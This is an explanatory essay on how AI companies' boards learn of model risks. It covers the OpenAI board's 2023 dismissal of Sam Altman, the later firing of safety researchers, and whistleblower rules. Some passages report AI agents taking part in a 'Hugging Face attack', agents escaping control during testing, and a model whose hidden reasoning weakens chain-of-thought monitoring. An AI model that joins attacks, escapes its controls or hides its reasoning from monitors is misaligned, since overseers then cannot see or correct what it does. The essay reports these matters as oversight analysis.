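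Anthropic's top executives are unusually powerful on its board. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board, according to Anthropic. A board's chair usually shapes its agenda, including how much time directors spend on a difficult finding. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve the risk report, which provides some check, but this officer is an employee too.

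Directors cannot follow hundreds of tests, so they need someone to select and explain the evidence. A chief executive may know, for example, that an alarming score came from a faulty experiment. But the chief executive also has reasons to keep some things from the board, a problem Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira analysed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007).

In one model of corporate boards, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him, and monitoring can lead them to make a decision for him. He has information they lack and chooses whether to share it. He wants good advice, but he also values control and prefers somewhat different projects from the ones shareholders want. If he shares what he knows, directors can advise him better, but they are also more likely to intervene. An independent board monitors him more strictly than a friendly one.

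A simplified version of the trade-off shows the result. Let *a* be what the directors' advice is worth to the chief executive, *m* the increase in the chance that they overrule him if he tells them what he knows, and *c* what being overruled costs him. He shares the information if

*a* > *m* × *c*

Suppose a chief executive values the board's advice at 3 and would lose 10 if the board overruled him. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the chance of being overruled by 20 percentage points, his expected loss is 2, so he shares it. If sharing it with a strict board raises the chance by 50 points, his expected loss is 5, so he keeps quiet, and the board has to advise and monitor him without the information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

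This is a reason to worry about how a strict safety committee gets its information, but a poor argument for making the committee friendly. In the economic model, the best board is the one that earns shareholders the highest returns. People outside the company gain nothing if directors hear about a danger but are too friendly to act. The result also assumes that the chief executive is free to stay silent. Anthropic's policy limits that freedom by requiring him to send the board his decision and the report behind it, although he still has some influence over how candid the report is.

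Expert directors may or may not help a board learn more about an unreleased model. A specialist such as Christiano can offer advice that a chief executive wants, which gives the executive a reason to tell him about the model. But Christiano would also understand what he was told better than most directors and might object to it, which could make the executive less willing to tell him.

Directors can know little about a model even when nobody hides anything from them, because learning about it takes effort. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with the right to decide may approve whatever a better-informed person recommends.

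Their model has a principal, here the board, and an agent, here management. They must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would be disastrous, so an uninformed party would rather do nothing than pick at random. The board has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and management has probability *e*. Each can raise its own probability through more effort, but effort is burdensome.

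If the board is informed, it chooses the project it likes best. If only management is informed, it recommends its own favourite. The board accepts, because the two sides' interests overlap enough to make the recommendation better than doing nothing. Management therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the board is informed 20% of the time and management 90% of the time. The board has the formal right to decide in every case, but it makes an informed choice in 20% of them. Management effectively decides in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough, so nothing happens.

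Aghion and Tirole also found that closer supervision makes management put less effort into investigating. Management's reward for investigating is that it sometimes gets the project it wants, which happens only when the board is uninformed. If *E* rises from 20% to 50%, that reward falls from 80% to 50% of its value with no supervision. This effect should be limited for AI companies because they need to test their models for commercial reasons anyway. It would be more serious for voluntary safety research that managers expected the board to use against them.

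In the theoretical model, nothing happens if nobody is informed. This assumption fits AI companies badly because research usually continues unless someone stops it, so a board that knows nothing about a training run has in effect allowed it. Requiring the directors' approval changes that default. Anthropic's rule about reports that rely on comparisons with rivals is therefore stronger than it might appear, since silence from the board or trust counts as a refusal.

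### How often would a warning get through?

A warning might have to pass through four layers to reach the board, such as the tester, the head of safety, an advisory group and the chief executive. If each layer passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, the board hears about 41% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Most warnings are lost even though no layer is especially unreliable.

If the board also has a second, independent channel that works half the time, it misses the warning only when both channels fail. That happens with probability 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30%, so the board hears the warning about 70% of the time. For the original chain to match this alone, each of its four layers would have to pass on about 92% of warnings.

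| Arrangement | Chance that the board hears the warning |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each passing on 80% | 41% |
| Four layers, each passing on 90% | 66% |
| Three layers at 80%, chief executive at 40% | 20% |
| Four layers at 80%, plus a second channel at 50% | 70% |
| Three layers at 80%, chief executive at 40%, plus the second channel | 60% |

The second channel helps most when the chief executive is the person least likely to pass a warning on, raising the board's chance of hearing it from 20% to 60%. All these probabilities are invented, and no company publishes the share of warnings that reach its directors, but the early signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack show that the problem is real. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a warning reaches the board without the details that made it alarming.

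The figures assume that a failure in one place does not make failure elsewhere more likely. Pressure to release a model may weaken every layer and the second channel at the same time. Suppose that in calm periods each layer passes on 95% of warnings and the second channel works 80% of the time, while under pressure the figures fall to 65% and 20%. If the two conditions are equally common, the averages are the same as before. The board hears 96% of warnings in calm periods but only 34% under pressure, when it probably needs them most. Overall, it hears 65%, and the second channel adds 15 percentage points instead of 29.

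The usefulness of a second channel therefore depends on who supplies its information and whether they face the same pressures. The Anthropic trust's regular briefings come from the company, so they may fail for the same reasons as the report to the board. An outside reviewer with no stake in the company is more independent, but still works from a document that the company's staff wrote. Internal auditors, evaluators embedded in the company, and employees who can contact directors themselves could all bring a board evidence that the chief executive had not selected.

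## What had OpenAI's board not been told before it dismissed Sam Altman?

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's directors received evidence about Sam Altman, the chief executive, that he had not selected himself. It came from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had collected most of it from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not clearly explain what they meant, which, as Fortune (2024) later observed, made Altman look like the victim of clumsy amateurs.

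Former directors and executives have since described what lay behind that phrase, several of them under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the organization's nonprofit mission. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board.

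Musk controls a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers had a strong motive to bring out testimony that damaged Altman. Still, the witnesses risked prosecution for perjury if they lied, a risk they would not face in a podcast interview.

### ChatGPT and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director, said in a 2024 interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She gave the same account in sworn video testimony, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works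 for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree on this point.

Toner cannot have meant every director, because Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sat on the board while running the company and presumably knew about the launch. Management did not tell the outside directors, whose job was to oversee those executives.

Toner also said Altman never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he claimed to have no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the fund at $175 million and describes directors as surprised to learn that he owned it. Altman gave up control of it in April 2024. The directors needed to know about his ownership to judge whether he had a conflict of interest, though owning the fund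 does not prove that he profited from it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Several of the other allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. It was not part of OpenAI's board of directors.

In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey's reporting, Altman told directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Tasha McCauley, another director, testified under oath that Altman claimed three variants of ChatGPT had been through the committee, when only one had at the time. The accounts describe the three items differently but probably refer to the same incident. McCauley and Toner served together, so McCauley may have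 learned of the discrepancy from Toner.

If McCauley is right, this was more serious than the silence about ChatGPT, because a false assurance discourages directors from asking questions.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the committee had approved it. Windows Central, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, described this as a major breach of confidence. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, confirmed the episode under oath, saying Microsoft had deployed the model through its Bing search engine before the committee evaluated it.

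Campbell did not think this version of GPT-4 was very dangerous, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She objected because she wanted OpenAI to establish reliable habits before the technology became more powerful. Her testimony supports the claim that Microsoft went ahead without a review. The claim that Altman failed to tell directors about it comes from Hagey's reporting.

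A third dispute arose in 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the committee. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Sutskever's testimony indicates that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The mismatch could have been a misunderstanding, but Murati kept screenshots, which later reached the directors.

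Altman defended himself at the trial as an honest and trustworthy businessperson, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He therefore disputes the general charge of dishonesty that his former colleagues based on these incidents.

Management was only part of the reason the directors knew so little. Nathan Labenz, one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that a version meant to refuse unsafe requests still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He supported the launch but told OpenAI that it was not close to having the model under control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He then approached a director, who had not tried GPT-4. Directors could have asked for access to the model, and by using it for an afternoon they would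 have learned something that they could not have learned from management's summaries.

### Sutskever's memo

By the autumn of 2023, several directors had left and six remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were executives. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent. A majority was four, so the independent directors could not remove Altman without an executive's vote.

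In a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures gave him that opportunity. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives a slightly different account from his later trial testimony, in which he said he had spent about a year collecting evidence.

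After Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had probably made the request. Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman, and he wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman. He sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear".

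The memo gave the board information that had not come through the chief executive, but Sutskever and Murati, the two executives behind it, were not independent sources. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

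One part of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He did not say that Murati was wrong, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge invites further investigation.

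In the memo, Sutskever suggested that directors talk to several employees he named. He did not know whether anyone had, and he could not recall discussing it with the other directors. The directors had reason for caution, since any interview might have alerted Altman. But when a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not approached the employees himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

Relations on the board were also getting worse. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He found this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and at one point supported asking her to leave, yet he sided with her a few weeks later. Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that her allegation is consistent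 with earlier newspaper reports.

### The Q* letter

Five days after the dismissal, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) offered a more dramatic explanation. Two unnamed people said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was linked to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve mathematical problems at about the level of a schoolchild. Researchers cared about this because mathematical problems usually have one right answer, so a model that reliably solves new ones may be reasoning and not merely imitating text.

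In Zee Business' version of the story, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, the sources called the letter a key development but only one of several factors in the dismissal. The researchers who supposedly wrote it did not respond to Reuters. Another unnamed person told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Other outlets, including *Fortune* (Hetzner, 2023), repeated the story, but they relied on the same two people as Reuters, so their articles add no independent support.

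Later evidence makes it unlikely that Q* caused the dismissal. As chief scientist, Sutskever was the director best placed to recognise a dangerous discovery, yet he testified that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and his memo was about lying and infighting. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The researchers may still have sent a letter, but one that mattered little to directors who had already lost confidence in Altman.

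The table shows how well the main claims are supported. "Documented" means a published record or court exhibit supports the claim, and "sworn" means a witness has testified to it. "Reported" means the claim comes from interviews or journalism, and "disputed" means the accounts contradict each other.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch | Sworn | Toner and Zilis |
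| Altman did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | Reported | Toner's interview and Hagey's reporting |
| Altman overstated how many changes had passed safety review | Sworn | McCauley |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the review | Sworn | Campbell |
| Altman did not tell directors about the Indian test | Reported | Hagey |
| Altman misstated legal advice about a new model | Sworn | Murati; Sutskever knew of it only through her |
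| Directors received a 52-page memo about Altman | Documented | The exhibit and Sutskever's deposition |
| Directors received a letter about Q* | Disputed | Two unnamed sources against one |

### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

The directors removed Altman from the board as well as from his job. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision only a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Investors had no say on the board. Altman had set up this arrangement to protect OpenAI from pressure from capital markets, according to a separate Fortune article (2023).

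Sutskever had thought the employees would not feel strongly either way, but more than 700 of them, the great majority, threatened to quit and join Microsoft. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say "there's been an evil coup".

Silicon UK's *OpenAI Made AI Breakthrough Before Ousting Of Sam Altman* reports that Nadella and other investors criticised the board. Microsoft had also offered jobs to both men, which made the employees' threat much more credible because they could now leave together and keep the same boss, rather than each giving up a salary and looking for work alone. Microsoft had no vote on the board and obtained further contractual rights over OpenAI only later, but it could still put heavy pressure on the board.

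OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, more bluntly than he put it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had some basis for this in the board's charter, which put the directors' duty to humanity first. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was certain that the board was not facing them.

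According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger on the weekend after the dismissal in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Sutskever then signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and later testified that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the three independent directors could still have outvoted him. They gave in because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors, Bret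 Taylor and Larry Summers.

Most of the staff could not judge the allegations because the board had not made them public. Some employees might have supported the dismissal if the directors had been able to explain what Altman had told them about safety reviews. But much of the directors' evidence was second-hand, and publishing it would have exposed Murati and raised questions they had not investigated.

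### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. That might raise doubts about their independence, although Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question it.

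WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The law firm found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

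Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that WilmerHale had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. This finding is narrow, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he has done requires it to. The lawyers could therefore accept that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman without endorsing their decision.

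WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors handled the dismissal. They acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) also highlights the finding that the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company. Sutskever later agreed that the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

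Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Two months later, it created a safety committee. Staff could use the hotline to raise concerns instead of sending disappearing emails, but directors would still have to check whether the concerns were true.

In her interview that May, Toner linked trust to safety, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. She and McCauley also criticised OpenAI's governance in *The Economist*. Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", as quoted in Channel Futures'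 *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

The directors do not seem to have dismissed Altman because they thought a particular model was dangerous or that research was moving too fast. But if McCauley's testimony is accurate, Altman had told them that models had passed a safety review when they had not. If directors cannot trust what they are told about safety tests, they lose their main way of finding out whether a model is dangerous, even if every model so far has been harmless. OpenAI has not released WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers examined that incident or what Altman said about it.

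## What happens when researchers take concerns past the chief executive?

Ilya Sutskever could send his memo straight to OpenAI's other directors because he was one of them. Most researchers don't have that access. They are often the first to see that a model is dangerous, because they run the tests and read the logs. But management decides whether they keep their jobs, which systems they can open and what they may tell other people. If managers reject a researcher's warning, the researcher can drop it, or take it to directors or outsiders and risk being accused of mishandling secrets.

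According to a New York Times report excerpted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. To take the concern further inside OpenAI, they would have had to go above the executives who had rejected it.

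Companies also have good reasons to control information. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. A company that let every employee decide which secrets to share would be easy to spy on. But confidentiality rules also let an executive remove a critic without mentioning the criticism, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is protecting its secrets or punishing dissent.

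A researcher who takes a concern to the board bears most of the cost, while nearly all the benefit of preventing an accident goes to other people. If a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 10% chance of being fired for going to the board, the expected loss is $200,000.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

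Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or main technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to a couple of directors, who then pressed management about security. He said management was very unhappy and he received a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board.

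The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive from ideas about future safety measures and then shared them with three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice. He said OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the security memo was a reason it was firing him over this instead of warning him again.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had told the board about the incident before he joined. OpenAI's response contradicts his account of why he lost his job but does not address his claim that he was warned for writing to directors. Any such warning would have discouraged other employees from contacting the board, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

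Other employees had taken similar security concerns to executives and directors even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to NDTV's article, which draws on five people familiar with the matter. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reports that the company says it protects its most sensitive projects with separate, restricted-access systems. The earlier complaints make his memo more credible, but they show that directors could hear about a problem for years without getting it fixed.

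### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

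Korbak and Balesni worried about losing the ability to read a model's thinking. Today's models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used these records to work out why the agents had joined in. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra can pass information through some of its internal layers more than once before producing each piece of text, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. In its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he agreed that a race to build models that nobody could monitor would be dangerous.

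Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what happened next. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

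On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny it. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

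The researchers say they received different explanations, none in writing. Understanding AI sets these out side by side:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
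| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

Wang says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company did not object to the access itself, which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

### The letter to the Safety and Security Committee

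On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter therefore went both to directors and to staff who work for the chief executive.

They wrote that Balesni had pursued his proposal "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", and believed senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still inventing them, because it had never run an investigation like this.

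They also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them, so they had no chance to correct what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They did not describe the memo, which could be a paper written for directors, a document that someone wrongly passed to them, or something else.

In their letter to the committee, the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask the committee to reinstate them or investigate the dismissals. They said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

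OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They agreed with the researchers that outside assessors and an industry-wide commitment to monitoring were needed.

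OpenAI told journalists that the three fired employees had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. METR declined to comment.

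### What outsiders cannot establish

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt and still have objected to how he did it. The company said it had not approved Signal for this kind of work, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt, so the researchers can no longer prove the messages were innocent, if they were.

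Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning about the loss of monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The timing fits his account, because all three researchers had been pressing for changes that could slow the company's research. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI's reasons looked like pretexts because it gave the three different reasons in simultaneous meetings. The leak inquiry could also explain the timing, although OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source.

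Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI was not simply purging critics. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. According to the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition to slow AI development. If the company had wanted to punish dissent as such, it could have punished hundreds of others. It could still have treated three people who worked closely with outside investigators more harshly than people who had only signed a petition.

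Outsiders cannot tell what information the three supposedly mishandled, what the further breach was, or who shared the board-level memo. They also cannot tell whether the director who talked to Balesni knew that he was under investigation, or whether any director approved the dismissals. OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence, as Mowshowitz accepted. But its staff cannot see that evidence when they decide whether to speak up, and Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it.

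### What the committee, Congress and California have done

The Safety and Security Committee has not publicly said that it looked into the dismissals. Research leaders, who are part of management, replied to the letter. The committee could ask management for the investigation's findings without publishing them. That would at least let directors judge whether fear of dismissal was likely to stop other warnings from reaching them.

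Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, but a letter from individual members, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a company to reply.

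California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing of AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is a claim for retaliation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The lawsuit might help to show how many of the incidents OpenAI reported to its directors. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

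OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on the same day as the lawsuit. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, that all three researchers considered the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge to embed evaluators.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned, as Vox reported in May 2024. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI. The New York Times valued that equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

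Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back vested shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. OpenAI had not enforced the threat, but people who believed the threat still had a reason to stay silent. A board that relied on former staff to reveal problems would have heard less from them and might not have known why.

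The directors' review of Altman's dismissal may have missed evidence for a similar reason. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. OpenAI announced its anonymous hotline when that review ended.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to:

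- stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets employees decide when the internal channels have failed. An employee could be wrong about the channels or the danger, and the company cannot take back a secret once it is public. But a rule that never allowed disclosure would leave the company as the only judge of its own conduct. Strong internal channels reduce this problem, because an employee who trusts the board to hear a concern has less reason to publish it.

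### Anthropic's process for reporting breaches

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to investigate these reports and protect the staff who make them from retaliation. The officer regularly reports breaches and corrective action to the board. If a complaint concerns the officer, Anthropic must have a way to send it to at least one director instead.

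This bypass explicitly covers the officer but not the chief executive. An employee who thinks Dario Amodei approved a risk report improperly would first have to tell someone who works for him and who also had to approve the report. The process also covers only breaches of the policy. Version 3.0 leaves Anthropic more discretion over when to pause, so a researcher could think a decision was reckless without being able to identify a rule it broke.

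The same version included a promise that no agreement would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic had acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and it told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise such concerns.

### California's anonymous channel

California enacted part of what the letter's signatories wanted in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Korbak, Balesni and Wang could plausibly have met that definition, but an engineer on another team who came across the same evidence might not, and most contractors would not. California's general whistleblower law protects more employees, but mainly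 when they report something they believe is illegal.

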